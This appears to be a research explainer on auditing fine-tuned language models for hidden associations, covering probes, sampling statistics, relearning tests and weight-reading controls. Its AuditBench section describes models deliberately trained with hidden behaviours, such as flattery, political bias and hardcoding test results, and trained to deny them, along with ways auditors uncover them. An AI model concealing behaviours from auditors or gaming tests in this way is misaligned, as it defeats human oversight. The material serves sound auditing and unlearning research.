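A probe succeeds only if Sennholt does better in the fine-tuned model than in both the base model and the shams. The table orders the probes from closest to the training texts to furthest from them.

| Probe | For Brandvik | Explanation that a failure makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the training wording | An obituary copied word for word up to the town's name | The model needs the original wording, or a condition that the passage supplies |
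| Log-probability of the linked name | Sennholt against other towns from the same texts, after the passage and after a plain question | The link moves the answer, but too little for sampling to reveal |
| Multiple choice | The question with four towns to choose from | The model can recognise the town but can't produce it |
| Direct and reversed questions | "Where did Brandvik work?" and "Which chemist worked in Sennholt?" | The link runs only in the direction that nobody asked about |
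| Paraphrases | "Which town was Brandvik's laboratory in?" | The wording of one question blocks the answer |
| Reasoning before the answer | A request to write down everything it knows about her first | The model has to recall something else on the way to the town |
| Two-step questions | "Which river runs through the town where Brandvik worked?" | The model uses the link but avoids the town's name |
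| Free text | A biography or a letter of condolence | The link appears only when nobody asks for it |

The investigator should cut off the copied obituary just before whichever of the two names comes second, and check that this name doesn't appear earlier in the passage, where the model could copy it. If the model completes the passage correctly and the controls don't, the model recalls the association, but the investigator still has to explain why ordinary questions fail. If the model can't complete even the passage, dependence on wording is no longer a good explanation, and later training that displaced the answer becomes a better one.

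A failure also means little unless the probe could have succeeded. The simplest check is to run the probe on other chemists from the same texts whose towns the model can name. *How to train your model organism* describes a model trained to apply a hidden rule about buying cars and to answer with a single "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, it gave no reasons. It had a rule, but its training had damaged its ability to hold a normal conversation. A Brandvik model that has lost the ability to answer questions would fail most of the battery regardless of what its weights stored.

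The log-probability comparison needs the most care, because fine-tuning on four hundred texts makes "Sennholt" likelier almost everywhere. Let L(a, b) be the change that fine-tuning made to the log-probability of town b after a question about person a. Take one other chemist, Halloran, and one other invented town from the texts, Harnfeld, and make sure that Halloran worked in neither town. The part of the change specific to Brandvik and Sennholt is then

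(L(Brandvik, Sennholt) − L(Brandvik, Harnfeld)) − (L(Halloran, Sennholt) − L(Halloran, Harnfeld)).

Suppose the four changes are 2.0, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.2. The result is (2.0 − 0.3) − (1.5 − 0.2) = 0.4. Fine-tuning has made Sennholt 7.4 times likelier as an answer about Brandvik (e² ≈ 7.4), but only a factor of 1.5 is specific to her (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). With many chemists and towns, the investigator would average over the alternatives.

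Anyone who has the weights can get these numbers from a single forward pass over the prompt and the name. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that this takes less compute than generating the text. She should also write the start of the answer ("Ottilie Brandvik worked in"). Otherwise "Sennholt" may have a tiny probability only because the model tends to begin with a full sentence.

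In multiple-choice questions, as with weight scores, the other towns should come from the training texts, so that the model doesn't pick Sennholt merely because it is familiar. The investigator should reorder the options each time and ask about other chemists with the same options.

Failures on the last two probes in the table are the least informative. Dai and colleagues' models failed most two-step questions about facts they could state almost perfectly, and a biography can leave out a town for many reasons. Still, either probe might succeed where a direct question fails. For example, a model trained to avoid the word "Sennholt" might name the town's river, if it knows which river that is.

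### Facts that only some contexts bring out

Calderon and colleagues measured how much the context of a question matters. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten tasks for each, and collected more than four million answers from 13 models. For each question q they sampled eight answers, and a further model marked them. The question's grade is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

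This leaves out the few answers that the marker could place in neither group.

They then define encoding and knowing a fact entirely by behaviour. A model *encodes* the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that imitate the training text. Gong and colleagues' definition of a known fact also needs only one success. A model *knows* the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, because someone who knows a fact should be able to answer however the question is put.

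One of the facts concerns the Scottish band Love and Money. In the first encoding task, the model read the Wikipedia article up to the words "along with bassist" and had to continue with the name Bobby Paterson. The second task gave the same context but ended by asking for the bassist's name. The four ordinary questions came without the article. Two asked for the bassist and two asked which band Paterson had helped to form, and each pair had one formal and one casual wording. The last four tasks were multiple-choice versions of these questions.

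The strongest models in the study, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% without *thinking* (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). The paper's detailed results give this range as 26 to 34%. With thinking, the models still failed to recall 11 to 12%. Smaller models, which are closer in size to most planted models, failed both to encode many facts and to recall many that they did encode. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters encoded about 76% of the facts, but it could not recall some of these without thinking, and they made up roughly 40% of all the facts.

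Direct recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages, close to the 99.5% for the most-visited fifth. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from the most-visited pages.

A fact is labelled "not known" even if the model answers three of the four questions perfectly and gets the fourth right half the time. Each encoded fact counts as a recalled association, because one of the encoding tasks did elicit it. The study therefore shows how badly a few ordinary questions can underestimate what a model has encoded, but it doesn't give an example of an association that no probe recovers.

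Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might bring out knowledge that seems to exist only inside a model. This could apply to the answers in Gekhman and colleagues' study that a linear probe ranked first but the model never gave in 1,000 samples. The high encoding rates make the idea plausible, but Calderon and colleagues didn't examine activations, so they couldn't test it on facts identified from internal evidence.

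The encoding tasks may also partly measure inference, since the article text before the answer typically runs to about a hundred words and a capable model might infer a name from it. The researchers chose answers that the text should not reveal and switched thinking off, but they had no comparison models that had never read the articles. The Brandvik investigator can use the base model and the shams for this comparison. She should call the association hidden only after a copied passage has failed to elicit it.

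### Which changes to a question help

Rewording seems to be the least useful change, at least for recent models. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing formal with casual wordings and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests.

Older work points the other way. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, on facts from 41 relations such as religion and record label. With one handwritten prompt per relation, the smaller version of BERT got 31.1% right. A weighted combination of prompts raised this to 39.6%, and counting a fact as correct if any prompt in the set succeeded raised it to 52.6%. Changing only "plays in" to "plays at" in a prompt about sports positions raised that prompt's accuracy by 23.2 percentage points.

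Jiang and colleagues conclude that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. The 52.6% figure calls for some caution, because trying dozens of prompts also gives the model dozens of guesses. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0% without any knowledge of the individual facts.

The two findings are compatible. Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates, so their tests would miss a rewording that helped the model recall some facts but made it fail on as many others. But if wording had anything like the effect it had on older models, some of the 104 tests should have detected it. For a modern model, the investigator's two hundred rephrasings were probably less useful than a few prompts that changed the context, direction or format.

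The direction of the question had a clearer effect. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when the order was reversed. This disadvantage disappeared on multiple-choice questions, where nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed version. Calderon and colleagues infer that models hold the link in both directions and only fail to produce the reverse answer.

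That inference is questionable because a model that sees "Love and Money" among the options could use the forward link, from the band to its bassist, to check whether the option fits. It would choose correctly without any link from Paterson to the band. Wikipedia facts may also appear in both orders elsewhere in the training data, whereas the invented facts used to demonstrate the reversal curse appeared in only one. If the Brandvik model passes only the reversed multiple-choice question, it has recalled the association, but the direction of the association remains uncertain.

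Thinking before answering helped more than any rewording of the question. In models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not directly know, compared with no more than 20% of the facts that they did not encode. The gains were larger on questions that the models found harder to answer without thinking. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, and Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. None of these facts needed several steps of reasoning, so thinking probably helped the models retrieve an answer rather than work it out.

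Models without this training gained less from being prompted to reason step by step. In three Gemma 3 models, reasoning made it more likely that at least one of eight answers would be correct, but less likely that the answers would be consistently correct. More varied guessing would have the same effect. If a small Brandvik model names Sennholt once at the end of a long chain of reasoning, the shams should get the same prompt before anyone counts that answer as a success.

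### Searching without a name to ask about

An auditor who has never heard of Brandvik has to find the subject before running most of the battery. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an automated auditor succeeds at this. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrated it, then trained all of them not to admit it.

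The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a comparatively small language model. It could chat with the model under investigation and, depending on the test, use one additional tool. At the end it named ten possible behaviours, and the run succeeded if one of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it submit raw text for the model to continue, without any chat formatting, did not help, and in two thirds of the runs that offered this tool, the agent never used it. A *scaffolded* version of the tool raised success to 58.0%. In this version, another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied openings, and the tool returned all the continuations. Both versions gave the agent the same kind of access, so the improvement came from a broader search.

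Most of this gain came from the models trained on documents, where scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs. The gain was much smaller for models trained on conversations. This fits the order of the battery, since raw text is closer to documents than to chats. The Brandvik texts are also documents, so an auditor could start with just the openings of letters and obituaries and see which names appear. In a simpler test of text completion, Sheshadri and colleagues prompted with the single word "Dear" and sampled fifty continuations.

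Another tool can expose a condition that the tester has not thought of. One hidden behaviour, giving only positive feedback, appeared only with researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model. When a scaffolded tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

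*White-box* tools, which read or alter activations, helped mainly with document-trained models that had the milder of two kinds of training against confession. With those models, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% across five such tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stricter training, the agent's success rate was about four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

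The choice of tool can greatly affect whether an auditor finds a behaviour. On one model, an auditor using only chat found scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. The auditor found it in 8 runs with a list of the model's active internal features, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with scaffolded text completion. If each chat-only run had an independent 1 in 16 chance of success, the auditor would need about 47 runs for a 95% chance of finding the behaviour at least once, so changing the type of search was far more efficient than repeating it.

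Often a tool produced useful evidence but the agent still failed. Sometimes the evidence distracted it. Agents that read summaries of earlier automated conversations questioned the model about a third as often as the chat-only agent, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. In other runs, the agent could not turn a clue into a hypothesis. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Its internal features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

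So an audit can fail even when the auditor uncovers a clue, because the auditor may not follow it up. These success rates also probably overstate how often an audit would find an entity association. Each hidden behaviour could appear in many conversations, and the agent had ten guesses, but an auditor is much less likely to come across a single fact about an invented chemist.

### How many samples a small shift needs

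Suppose that after the question about Brandvik, the base model has only two possible answers, Vienna and Sennholt, and that Sennholt's logit is 8 lower. Treating each town as one token, the probability of Sennholt is

p = e⁻⁸ / (1 + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.0003.

Fine-tuning then raises Sennholt's logit by 2, which leaves it 6 below Vienna's and gives Sennholt a probability of about 0.0025. The association has made Sennholt more than seven times as likely as before, but the model still outputs Vienna 99.75% of the time.

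The chance that n independent samples all miss an answer of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this to several gaps.

| Sennholt's logit behind Vienna's | Probability of Sennholt | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (base model) | 0.0003 | 97% | about 8,900 |
| 6 (fine-tuned model) | 0.0025 | 78% | about 1,200 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 16% | about 165 |
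| 2 | 0.12 | almost zero | 24 |

Seeing Sennholt once in 1,200 samples would still not establish that fine-tuning had changed anything, because the base model would produce it at least once in that many samples about a third of the time. The investigator can settle this by comparing log-probabilities, which takes one forward pass through each model and has no sampling error. The log-probability of Sennholt is −8.0 before fine-tuning and −6.0 afterwards. The investigator then needs the controls from the battery to tell whether the shift is specific to Brandvik.

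Whether Sennholt appears also depends on how the software chooses tokens. If it always takes the most likely one, Sennholt never appears at any of these gaps. In an example from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), this method failed to reproduce a memorised passage because the right token ranked second at one point. When the software sampled from the 40 most likely tokens instead, the full passage had a 16.2% chance of appearing, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

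Sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens can miss an association. If "Senn" ranks 41st, its probability under that setting is zero, and no number of samples will reveal it. A probability such as 0.0025 is therefore well defined only for a stated prompt and sampling method, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines the chance of generating an exact target in this way.

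Sampling at a higher *temperature*, the constant that divides every logit, makes rare answers appear more often. At a temperature of 2, the gap of 6 shrinks to 3, the probability rises to 0.047, and 62 samples give a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. But the base model's probability rises by a larger factor, to 0.018, so the ratio between the models falls from 7.4 to 2.6. In a real vocabulary, thousands of other tokens also become more likely, and many of the additional answers will be nonsense.

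Sampling is still necessary for models whose owners don't release token probabilities, which is one reason Calderon and colleagues used it. Their eight samples per question were enough to tell whether a model is usually right, but 43% of the time all eight would miss an answer with a 10% probability.

### What a run of failures can bound

If Sennholt appears in none of n independent samples, the investigator can calculate how large its probability might still be. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

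(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 200 failures the bound is 0.015, six times the probability of 0.0025 in the example. To lower the bound to 0.0025, she would need 1,200 failures.

The bound applies only to the source of the samples. If she asked one question 200 times, it bounds the probability of Sennholt for that question at that temperature. If she drew 200 questions at random from a large list, it bounds the average probability over the list. If she wrote 200 questions by hand, the rule gives no bound for any other questions, because she did not draw the 200 at random.

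Even when a bound on the average probability is correct, some questions may still get the answer every time. Suppose that, in a list of 10,000 questions, 100 always bring out Sennholt and the rest never do. The average probability is 1%, which is below the 1.5% bound, and a random sample of 200 questions has a 13% chance of including none that work. Asking each of the 200 questions ten times would not change that chance. With 2,000 failures she might claim a bound of 0.15%, but repeated answers to one question are not independent draws from the list.

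The model can behave in any way on a prompt that is not on the list. Suppose it always names Sennholt after a six-letter code, like the codes in Goel and colleagues' adapters, and never without it. If it were asked a million questions without the code, it would never name Sennholt, and we could validly bound the probability of its doing so at three in a million, but only for questions without the code.

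The bound is more useful if she draws separate samples for different kinds of prompt, such as passage completions, direct questions and biographies. With 200 failures in each of eight kinds, each kind has a bound of 1.5%. For all eight bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, she has to allow each an error probability of 0.05/8, which raises them to about 2.5%. Pooling all 1,600 failures would give a tighter bound of 0.19%, but a pooled bound can be low even when most of the prompts are easy paraphrases and few or none are passage completions.

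An auditor with no particular town in mind needs a different calculation, because any of the unseen answers might be the important one. *CITE* (2026) gives a bound that covers all of them at once. With a 5% chance of error, it is the smallest u for which

(1 − u)ⁿ / u ≤ 0.05.

After 200 samples this gives a bound of 3.2%, about twice the bound for a town named in advance. The larger bound remains valid if the auditor checks the results after every answer and stops whenever she likes.

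That bound limits each unseen answer separately, but many rare answers can add up. A standard estimate of the combined probability of all unseen answers is the share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once. If 30 of 200 answers are towns that the model named only once, the unseen towns have a combined probability of about 15%, and the search is far from complete. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on the combined probability of failure types that testing has not revealed. The paper checks these bounds on 4,961 recorded sessions in which every failure type is known, drawing 3,000 sessions at random in each of 1,000 trials. It can calculate the true total because it draws the samples from the same collection that defines that total. An auditor chooses her own source of prompts, which may not include the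 obituary that would bring out Sennholt.

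## Using further training as a test of what remains

When a search of a model's behaviour fails to find an association, the association may be missing or only hard to reach. Training the model further and seeing how easily the association comes back can help distinguish the two. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described *savings*, the effect that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Neural networks show savings too. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network needed less retraining each time a forgotten task returned. If the Brandvik model learns "Sennholt" in fewer steps than a model that never had the link, it probably retained some of that link.

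An investigator can run this test in two ways. In a relearning test, she trains the model on the target link itself and counts the steps it takes to relearn it. In a held-out test, she trains the model on other links from the same texts and checks whether the target link returns. Faster relearning is evidence only of a trace, because the retraining supplies the answer. If Sennholt returns in a held-out test, the association is usable rather than recalled, and the extra training is the specified alteration.

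For Brandvik, the procedure could look like this:

1. Keep the fine-tuned model unchanged and work on copies.
2. Split the chemists in the training texts at random into two groups, with Brandvik in the held-out group, and write questions and answers about the other group only.
3. Check that these answers don't give away the held-out ones. If fifty chemists each worked in a different one of fifty towns, training on 49 would reveal the last by elimination, so several chemists should share each town.
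4. Train copies of the fine-tuned model, the base model and the shams on these questions, with identical settings.
5. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, compare the log-probability of Sennholt with that of matched towns, and measure accuracy on the whole held-out group.
6. In fresh copies, train on the link between Brandvik and Sennholt itself, and count the steps each model needs.

### Relearning a single link

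*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the last step. Zhou taught copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Some copies were trained on the correct pairing, control copies on text about Myrorak and text about zoridium but never the two together, and others on text saying that Myrorak's element was queltrium. Each fact was used in all three conditions across the copies, so differences between facts cancelled out.

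All the copies then started on a stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made the old answers harder to elicit. After 100 steps of this, Zhou retrained them on the correct facts. Let L(u) be the log-odds of the right answer among eight possible elements after u retraining steps. The gain is

g(u) = L(u) − L(0).

Zhou averaged the gain over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Copies that had once learned the fact gained 0.177 more than the controls, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2, and the difference was positive in all three random seeds. By a rougher calculation, earlier learning saved 0.69 of a step, about 18% of the just under four steps needed for a fact the model had never seen.

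The copies that had learned a wrong element relearned no faster than the controls, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the advantage. But the wrong answer may have slowed them slightly. Sham models with shuffled pairings could be slowed in the same way, which would exaggerate the real model's advantage. Sham models with the pairings removed are therefore the safer main comparison.

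Before retraining, the copies that had learned the facts still favoured the right answers slightly more than the controls did, so the associations counted as recalled under a log-probability comparison, like the displaced facts in O'Neill and colleagues' study. The advantage remained when Zhou adjusted for this initial difference.

A test on one fact would be much less reliable. Each of Zhou's averages covers 192 facts, and the reported intervals imply that the difference varied between facts with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 1.0, several times the average effect. An investigator would probably learn nothing either way from the relearning speed for Brandvik alone, and would have to test many associations from the same training together.

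### Training on some facts to recover others

The held-out test comes from research on unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to sets of facts that can't be guessed from one another. They then retrained the model, Llama 3 8B, on four fifths of each set (628 multiple-choice questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Their measure was

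recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods. The methods had hidden most of this information rather than removing it.

The result was weaker for facts learned by fine-tuning, which is the relevant case for Brandvik. The researchers fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people, then applied unlearning. One method, which disturbs the model's activations, again had a high recovery rate. The other two, which train against the facts or train on wrong answers, had rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model with no trace of the facts would have a recovery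 rate of about 31%, so these two methods left little or nothing that the test could detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes changes that are relatively superficial and easy to reverse.

They also checked whether the test could detect birthdays that were certainly still in the weights. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the layers, froze those layers, and trained only the second half to suppress some of the answers. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. This makes it more plausible that removal explains the low recovery rates, although the check covered only one way of hiding facts.

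Later work suggests that facts learned by fine-tuning often do survive unlearning. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), retraining quickly restored facts about fictional authors after several unlearning methods, but the retraining data contained those facts. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues avoided this problem in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) by not retraining the model under test. They fine-tuned models on fictional authors and then trained them to answer "I don't know" to questions about a few of them. They unlearned other authors in a separate copy to find the direction in which unlearning moves the activations. Subtracting this direction from the first model's activations restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. They used the forgotten facts to tune how strongly to apply the subtraction, so these figures are upper bounds,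 but random directions recovered much less. Results were similar for gradient ascent, which is closely related to one of the methods that had resisted Deeb and Roger's retraining.

A model may need very little retraining data to recover unlearned facts that are not in that data. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearning reduced a model's accuracy on a set of facts to zero. Retraining on a tenth of the set then raised accuracy on the remaining facts to more than 60% in the most affected case.

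All these tests depend on the model's failures sharing a cause. Training on other chemists can reverse a general tendency to answer that no information is available. But if the model already names the other chemists' towns and fails only on Brandvik, there may be no general tendency to reverse. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss facts hidden separately, each in a different part of the network.

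### A lost first language

Savings can also appear when a behavioural test finds almost nothing. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, imitating the experience of children adopted from abroad. To measure what remained of German, they took the part of the model that processes sound, as it changed during training, and connected it to the original German part that writes the words. Within 4,000 training steps on French, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had dropped to 25.9%, compared with 25.4% for shuffled audio, so the German part was getting almost nothing useful from the sound.

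When the researchers trained these models on German again, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had previously trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had trained on English and then French. These figures imply that starting with English saved less than 2% of the steps, so nearly all of the advantage came from the earlier German training.

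To locate the advantage, Plantinga and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between the models with early German and the French-only models, briefly retrained parts of the exchanged layers on French so that they worked with the layers around them, and repeated the relearning test. Exchanging the first four of the twelve sound-processing layers had the largest effect. They write in their abstract that the advantage disappeared, but in the main text they make only the weaker and safer claim that the exchange removed a significant fraction of it.

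An investigator could make the same exchange between the Brandvik model and a sham to find which layers carry any savings. But this study concerned the sounds of a whole language, and a single link between two names could well leave less behind. The traces were also in layers that process sound before the model distinguishes speech sounds such as vowels and consonants, and the researchers expect higher-level knowledge to leave weaker traces.

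### When relearning takes longer than learning

Retained information does not always make relearning faster. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, ranging from rules for adjacent tokens to rules for the whole sequence. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of the rules at each level. The models soon stopped using the other half, the deleted rules. For orders of magnitude more steps, however, a linear probe could still identify from the activations which symbol a deleted rule stood for.

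The researchers then retrained one model on the full grammar, starting from different points in its fine-tuning. They counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45% of those it used, close to the 50% expected from the full grammar. At every level, the model took more steps to relearn the rules if it had been fine-tuned for longer. This slowdown began while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate, so the loss of internal information cannot be its only cause. Luo and colleagues explain that fine-tuning keeps making the deleted rules less probable, and retraining has to reverse this first.

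Relearning level 1 always took longer than learning it from scratch. Relearning levels 2 to 4 was much faster than learning them from scratch, as long as the internal information was intact. After the longest fine-tuning, only level 4 was still faster to relearn than to learn from scratch. These results come from a single random seed.

A second experiment shows that slow relearning is ambiguous, because it can occur both when a model suppresses information and when it loses it. The researchers trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. When they reintroduced French soon after the model had stopped producing it, the model began producing it again almost at once. After 1,000 or more steps of training on English, relearning French took almost as long as in a model that had never seen it, and by then the model's internal representation of French had also deteriorated.

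The learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step, also matters. In the grammar experiments, the time needed to suppress a rule scaled as 1/η, and the time before its representation deteriorated scaled as 1/η². With a learning rate ten times lower, it would take ten times as many steps to suppress the rule and a hundred times as many before its representation deteriorated. An auditor who knew the training settings could use this scaling to judge how likely a suppressed association is to survive, although it may not hold for single facts in a large model.

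The number of steps also depends on where each model starts. Suppose each retraining step raises Sennholt's logit relative to Vienna's by 1 in a sham and by 1.5 in the Brandvik model. If Sennholt starts 8 behind in the sham and 15 behind in the Brandvik model after suppression, it catches up with Vienna after 8 steps in the sham and 10 in the Brandvik model. The step count suggests that the Brandvik model retained nothing, even though it learns the link 50% faster. Zhou's gain, which subtracts each model's starting value, would show the difference in speed.

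Subtraction is only a partial solution, because the rate of gain can depend on the starting level. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models saved throughout unlearning, choosing ones with nearly equal accuracy before retraining. The Brandvik investigator could likewise choose saved versions of the real and sham models that give Sennholt the same log-probability before further training.

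Slow relearning does not prove erasure, even when the comparison is with a model that never had the information. *UNO* (2025) describes image generators that had unlearned one kind of image. After brief retraining on handwritten digits, they produced less of the forgotten kind than a generator trained without it. On faces, they produced 33 to 53% more. Each figure comes from one run, but an unlearned model can evidently be slower to relearn the information than a model that never had it is to learn it.

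### Controls for retraining

A fast recovery can mislead too, and different explanations call for different controls.

| Problem | Control |
|---|---|
| Retraining changes the model, and any disturbance might release the answer | An untouched original, and another copy trained for as long on unrelated text |
| The new data teach the answer or make it easier to guess | The base model and shams, with identical retraining |
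| Retraining restores a general skill of answering | The same shams, plus questions on other facts that the model knows |
| The model learns faster because the names are familiar | Shams that contain both names without the pairing, and a copy taught a false town |
| The models start from different levels | Gains from each model's own start, and saved versions with matching starts |

Leakage can occur even when the people are invented. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the model Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some fictional authors and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 was made before these authors were invented, so it could not have known anything about them, yet its accuracy on the held-out authors rose significantly. Patterns in the questions had presumably made the right options easier to guess. Without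 a control model that never learned the facts, an evaluator could mistake this rise for the return of hidden knowledge.

The choice of retraining data also matters. In *BLUR* (2025), recovery was stronger when the new data overlapped more with the unlearned material, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes recovery to shared syntax. If training on unrelated text restores an association, that is the clearest evidence that the association was still in the weights, because the text contains nothing about chemists or towns. In *Erase or Hide?*, even unrelated retraining brought back target facts in most of the unlearned models.

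A model may have stored a fact even if retraining recovers it by restoring a general skill. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning cut a model's accuracy on a biology test from 64.4% to 29.9%, and retraining on five other examples raised it to 62.4%. Five examples cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived. If the Brandvik model can name Sennholt after retraining but the shams still cannot, the Brandvik model had kept the link and lost only the ability to express it.

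The skill can also be narrower than it appears. Feng and colleagues found that retraining restored accuracy when they scored the letter of the chosen option, but not when they scored the probability of the answer's text, particularly for one unlearning method. For Brandvik, the investigator should therefore measure the probability of the name "Sennholt" as well as whether the model chooses option B.

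The false-town control helps with relearning tests. The investigator teaches one copy of each model that Brandvik worked in Sennholt and another that she worked in Harnfeld, which appears as often as Sennholt in the original texts. If the fine-tuned model learns Sennholt faster than Harnfeld and the shams learn both equally fast, neither familiarity with her name nor practice with the question can explain the difference.

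Finally, before claiming that the Brandvik model and a sham behaved alike until retraining, the investigator should measure how much two shams differ from each other. Zhou had planned to treat two learning histories as behaviourally equivalent only if the distance between the models' answer distributions was below 0.03 on a standard scale. But models with the same history and different random seeds were 0.040 apart, so even they would have failed this test.

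## Deciding what a mismatch shows

When a weight test links Brandvik to Sennholt but no probe in the battery gets the model to name the town, six explanations are worth distinguishing. The table gives an observation that distinguishes each explanation from the others.

| Explanation | Observation that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| False weight reading | The test gives the same result on updates from unrelated training |
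| Trace without the claimed content | The result disappears on unrelated updates but persists in shams that saw both names in other pairings |
| Effect too small to sample | After a plain question about Brandvik, Sennholt's log-probability has risen by more than the controls explain |
| Battery missed the right context | A new context, such as a copied obituary, brings out Sennholt in this model but not in the shams |
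| Suppression or replacement by later training | An earlier saved version of the model gives the answer |
| Link stored but unused | No saved version gives the answer, but an intervention chosen in advance makes this model give it, and the shams still don't |

Only the last two rows describe an association that the model's behaviour really hides. If the effect was too small to sample, or the battery did not include the right context, a better probe recovers the association and the mismatch disappears. Several explanations can also hold at once. For example, later training might lower Sennholt's probability so far that sampling misses it.

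### Readings that owe little to the weights

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tried to recover *skill documents*, short instructions for a kind of task, from LoRA adapters that encode them. One of their methods trained a language model to write the document from an encoding of the adapter's weights. For skills outside its training data, the model's documents contained 22.7% of the original key instructions. With the encoding of a different skill's adapter, they still contained 22.5%. The model also received keywords and similar instructions that a simpler method had found from the weights, and these clues probably account for its score. A model that used only the clues scored 22.3%, and its score fell to 1.6% when they came from the wrong adapter.

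The Brandvik investigator can run the same control with any public adapters for her base model. If the test also finds a link between Brandvik and Sennholt in those adapters, her result comes from the test or the names rather than from her model's fine-tuning.

The control with the wrong adapter matters most when the reader can guess well. Swadha and colleagues also had an agent compare a base model with its adapted version and write instructions from the differences. In a household game, a model given these instructions won 58% of its games, compared with 52% when the agent had studied an adapter for another task, a difference that could easily be chance. The game mostly rewards sensible behaviour, which an agent can work out without the adapter. When the adapter had learned arbitrary conventions for a software configuration file, the instructions produced an exact match 21% of the time,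 while instructions from the wrong adapter never did. An invented town is a good test case because it is also hard to guess.

Language models that read raw weights may have a related weakness. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on small image classifiers. The model did local arithmetic accurately but seemed to recognise weight patterns from familiar architectures and datasets rather than trace what an arbitrary network computes.

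A weight test can also detect a real property of the update other than the link. In Swadha and colleagues' study, an encoder that read only the weights picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. But the trained channel from weights to text conveyed only about one bit of information about a 1,000-token document, far less than the 13.4 bits needed to identify one of the 11,000 training skills. So a test could identify the Brandvik update as one about chemists and towns without revealing who worked where.

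How concentrated an update is gives even weaker evidence of what the model learned. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles, computer code, and Wikipedia articles with the words in random order. The scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates, with 9% and 21% of their energy (the sum of the squared singular values) in the strongest direction, compared with 4% and 8% for the instruction updates. A few strong directions in ΔW therefore do not imply that the model learned anything coherent.

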